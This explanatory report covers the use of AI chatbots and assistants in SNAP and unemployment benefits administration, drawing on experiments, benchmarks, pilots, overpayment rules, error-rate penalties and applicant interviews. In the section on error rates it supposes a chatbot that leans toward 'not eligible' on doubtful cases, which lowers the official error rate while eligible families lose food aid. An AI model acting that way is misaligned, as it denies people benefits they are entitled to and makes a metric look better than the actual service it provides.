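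The chatbot scored 85% by itself, while even caseworkers who were given suggestions that were right at least 96% of the time averaged only 76%. This doesn't show that clients should ask the chatbot directly, mainly because each test question already contained the facts needed to answer it. Real clients leave facts out, as people with legal problems do, and someone has to ask for them.

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests general-purpose models on questions that SNAP clients might ask and grades each answer against about seven criteria that SNAP policy experts have validated. In the original study, published in June, 12 models met 28% of the criteria on average when they had to answer immediately. They met 53% when they could ask follow-up questions to another AI playing the client, and 58% when they could also search the web.

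The best model in October 2026, Claude Opus 5, met 77% of the criteria. Missing a criterion doesn't always mean giving wrong advice, and the AI grader agreed with experts only about 81% of the time. Vals AI still concludes that general-purpose AI is not yet a reliable source of information about SNAP. Its experts found that models struggled with local office procedures, which often aren't published online. A caseworker who deals with the same office every week is likely to know its procedures.

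### Nava's 40% and the 14-week pilot

In Nava's own report, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy "by an average of 40%". Gosciak and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the Nava report, put the average gain at 21 percentage points, from 49% to 70%. Both can be true, because a rise of 21 points from 49% is a relative gain of about 43%. Nava's summary doesn't show how the 40% was calculated, but it is most likely a relative gain too. A charity director who read the 40% as percentage points would expect caseworkers to score 89%, and no group came close to that.

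The figure also averages over simulated chatbots of every quality, so it doesn't measure Nava's chatbot itself. More than half of the caseworkers who saw suggestions had a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time. But the averaging doesn't seem to exaggerate the benefit, since the group whose suggestions were closest to Nava's in quality gained 24 points.

Nava tested the real chatbot in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Amplifi, a nonprofit that provides software for caseworkers, built the chatbot into a tool they already used. About 65% of the caseworkers tried it, sending an average of 14 questions each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. Nava explains that some caseworkers forgot about the chatbot because they rarely needed it, and others preferred official websites. Some worried that its rules were out of date and wanted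 every answer to show when it had last been updated.

That worry was sensible, because Congress changed SNAP considerably in July 2025 and an answer based on the old rules reads just as well as a current one. Caseworkers also judged accuracy poorly in the experiment, so a date is more useful to them than their own impression of the answer.

The pilot provides little evidence on whether clients received better advice. Chen and colleagues reported use, satisfaction and reading level, and found promising but inconclusive signs that the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier. Their summary gives no count of wrong answers that reached clients. The chatbot wrote at a 10th to 12th grade level, above the recommended 8th grade, so caseworkers would often have had to simplify its answers. Rewording could introduce mistakes, but it also forces caseworkers to think about what the answer means.

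Nava itself decided when the chatbot was ready. It kept revising the software until it appeared highly accurate in technical tests and caseworkers found it promising, but Nava doesn't say in its summary what level of accuracy it required. It held more than 75 research sessions with caseworkers, experts and families, so families had some influence on the design, and 12 caseworkers sat on an advisory council. Nava also doesn't say in the summary whether clients in the pilot knew that a chatbot had helped with their advice, or whether they could ask their caseworker not to use it.

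### Colorado's unemployment examiners

Professionals can also like a tool that doesn't help them. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI aid with eight examiners who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. When a worker says she quit because of unsafe conditions and her employer disagrees, the examiner sends them follow-up questions. The AI suggested topics and drafted questions, which the examiner could edit, delete or add to.

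The examiners worked on past claims, so nobody's benefits were at stake. They used the AI in alternate weeks and produced 788 drafts in all. Members of the agency's quality team compared drafts for the same claim without knowing which ones the examiners had written with the AI.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Examiners who found the AI useful | 8 of 8 |
| Examiners who thought it saved time | 4 of 8 |
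| Average time saved per draft | 4 seconds, which could be chance |
| Quality of drafts with and without the AI | No significant difference |

An agency that relied on the examiners' opinions would probably have adopted the tool, and one that compared the AI with past practice might have too. The quality team preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questions examiners had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. But it also preferred the drafts that examiners wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Without the weeks in which examiners worked unaided, the improvement would have been attributed to the AI. The examiners in the trial may have been better than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew others would judge their work.

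The tool may still help some people. Two examiners said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the quality team strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. Two people is a very small sample, but the result fits the Los Angeles finding that AI helps users most where their knowledge is weakest. A stronger model might also do better, since the state used a small one that it could run on its own secure system.

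Unlike the caseworkers in Los Angeles, the Colorado examiners seem to have supervised the AI well. They sent its draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and their edits improved it. They worked in their own specialty with the claim in front of them, and an irrelevant question is easier to spot than a misstated rule. The caseworkers said that only about half of the test questions resembled their daily work. But expertise can't fully explain the difference, because the caseworkers also abandoned right answers on easy questions.

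### The SNAP Policy Navigator

Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that works on technology for public services, announced a partnership with Anthropic on 8 May to build tools for government caseworkers. With the first tool, the SNAP Policy Navigator, a caseworker can ask how a change in a client's income affects benefits, and Claude answers in plain language with sources and suggested next steps. In Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026), Jana Rhyu of Code for America said the user "gets clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility".

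That division may be hard to keep in practice. If the Navigator wrongly classifies a kind of income as countable and that income puts the client over the limit, the caseworker's decision follows almost automatically. The consequences could also be more direct than in Los Angeles, where the nonprofit's caseworker only gives advice and a county official still examines the claim.

The partners describe the Navigator as a pilot, but neither the announcement nor Route Fifty reports any accuracy results, a threshold or a comparison with caseworkers working alone. Code for America says every response is "grounded in verified federal, state, and county policies". Access to official policies should help, especially with recent changes, though New York's chatbot also drew on official pages. The Vals AI results don't show how accurate the Navigator is, because the models in that test had to search the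 open web. The partners could repeat the Los Angeles experiment with training cases, giving some caseworkers the Navigator and deliberately including a few wrong answers.

### Who pays for wrong advice

Under the federal regulation on SNAP debts, 7 CFR 273.18, a household that receives too much SNAP usually has to repay the excess, even when the agency made the mistake. If the household still receives SNAP and nobody committed fraud, the state can normally take 10% of its monthly benefit or $10, whichever is greater, until it has repaid the debt. A state may reduce a debt that the household probably cannot repay within three years.

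Suppose a client receives a cash gift from her brother every month. Gosciak and colleagues note that chatbots sometimes wrongly say that clients needn't report such gifts. Her caseworker passes on this advice, and she is overpaid $60 a month for ten months, so she owes $600. If her benefit is $300 a month, the state can take $30 of it for 20 months. The regulation doesn't make the nonprofit or the chatbot's developer repay any of this. An official may also suspect that she hid the gifts, and she will find it hard to show otherwise unless she or the caseworker kept a record of the advice.

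When advice makes a benefit too small, the household loses money, but the loss is less visible. States must restore benefits that a household lost through the agency's error, generally for up to a year. But if the retired woman left out her taxi fares because a nonprofit told her to, the agency calculated correctly from the form it received, so she will probably never recover the money.

### The error rate and what it leaves out

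States have a growing financial interest in accuracy. The federal government judges them by the SNAP payment error rate, which *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains in detail. Each month, state auditors take a random sample of households that receive SNAP, interview them again and work out what they should have received. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. A state that pays out $100 million, overpaying some households by $6 million and underpaying others by $4 million, has a rate of 10%, although its net overspending is only $2 million. Small errors don't count, and the limit for these was $56 in the 2024 financial year.

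The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs the programme, put the national error rate at 10.62% in the 2025 financial year (USDA, 2026), down from 10.93% the year before. USDA (2025) notes that the rate does not measure fraud, and many of the errors are ordinary mistakes in applying complicated rules.

Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. From October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of the cost. A state that issues $2 billion a year would owe at least $100 million at a rate of 6% and nothing at 5.9%. Grocery Dive reports that the first bills will depend on error rates from the 2025 or 2026 financial year, whichever the state chooses. Both years are over, so a chatbot introduced now can reduce only later bills.

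The new charge gives states a reason to want better advice for applicants, even from nonprofits they don't control, because an unreported gift can become an error in the state's sample. But the sample includes only families who receive benefits, so wrongly turning a family away doesn't raise the error rate. Magesh and colleagues cite federal figures according to which 44% of SNAP denials were incorrect. That is far too high, even though the figure measures "case and procedural" errors and some of these families may have been ineligible but had their cases handled improperly.

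If a chatbot tended to say "not eligible" when a case was doubtful, agency staff who followed it would approve fewer borderline cases, which are often the ones that produce payment errors. The state's official payment error rate might then fall while more eligible families went without food benefits. An agency that judged its chatbot by that rate alone would count this as a success, so it should also have someone check a sample of the denials.

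Chohlas-Wood's own study has a similar limit. It simulates an AI that reads approved cases before payment and flags possible mistakes for an experienced reviewer. Under the main assumptions, choosing cases by statistical risk alone costs about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. That is a strong reason to try the idea, but the simulation assumes that the AI finds 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags are right. It also uses records of households that received SNAP, so it can't show whether AI would help families that a state wrongly refused.

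### What applicants want from these tools

Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people who had applied for SNAP and been refused at least once. The interviewees tried a chatbot based on GPT-4o and a state policy manual. They liked being able to ask as many questions as they wanted, at any hour, without waiting on hold or feeling judged.

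They also wanted ways to judge the answers. One wanted the chatbot to "tell where in the regulations it is". The same person said that an AI whose information ended in 2022 would be no use because the rules keep changing. The Los Angeles caseworkers made much the same complaint. Several wanted a human to handle the difficult parts, such as the eligibility interview. Another hoped that a chatbot could explain why an application had failed and help with an appeal or a new application.

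Applicants disagreed about whether AI would be fair. One feared it would refuse more people, while another expected it to be more neutral than a caseworker who, the applicant said, had falsely recorded an income of tens of thousands of dollars. They also trusted different organisations. One preferred a chatbot from a university or a local food bank, and another looked for a government web address.

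Half of the ten interviewees accepted the chatbot's answers without wanting to check them, although the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Nine had a university degree, and all came from an online forum about SNAP, so other applicants may check even less. Citations are therefore worth providing, but they can't be the main safeguard.

### What a benefit notice lets a claimant check

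Claimants usually have their best chance to find a mistake after the decision. In California, the county must send a Notice of Action that explains why it has approved, refused, reduced or ended CalFresh benefits. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) point out in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* that this notice is often the only visible justification, whether software or an official applied the rules.

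The paper describes a notice that told a person living alone in San Diego County that benefits had ended because "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one". From this, the claimant can dispute the household size if, say, her daughter has moved in. She can also ask how the county calculated her income and compare it with her own records. The county had counted $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. If the unemployment benefits had already stopped, she would have had a good reason to appeal.

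Many notices are less helpful. The applicants who spoke to Jo and colleagues described vague denials and calculations they couldn't follow, and some applied again without knowing what had gone wrong. A chatbot could help by explaining the reason for a denial and listing the documents that might disprove it. But in the Vals AI tests, models met only about 41% of the criteria on questions about denials. That figure is very uncertain because there were only three such questions, but it gives little reason for confidence in the models.

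Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built software to check whether the reason given in a notice could legally justify the decision. They tested it on 50 cases from California's appeal hearings and on faulty versions they made by reversing the outcome, so that a notice might give excessive income as the reason for an approval. The software classified about 98% of the examples correctly. Real mistakes are usually less obvious than a reversed decision, and the software can't check whether the income figure itself is right. It might still help a county catch defective notices before sending them, or help an advocate find grounds for an appeal.

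Under federal SNAP rules, a household generally has 90 days to ask for a hearing. If it asks before a cut takes effect, its benefits can usually continue until the decision, but it has to repay the extra money if it loses. This makes an appeal risky for someone who isn't sure whether the notice is right. That person may ask a nonprofit caseworker, who may then ask the chatbot.

A notice also can't correct advice that the client followed before she applied. The retired woman's notice will show an accurate calculation based on a form without taxi fares, so she won't learn from it that she could have claimed them. If a caseworker wrongly tells someone that she isn't eligible and she never applies, the county makes no decision, so she receives no notice and has nothing to appeal.
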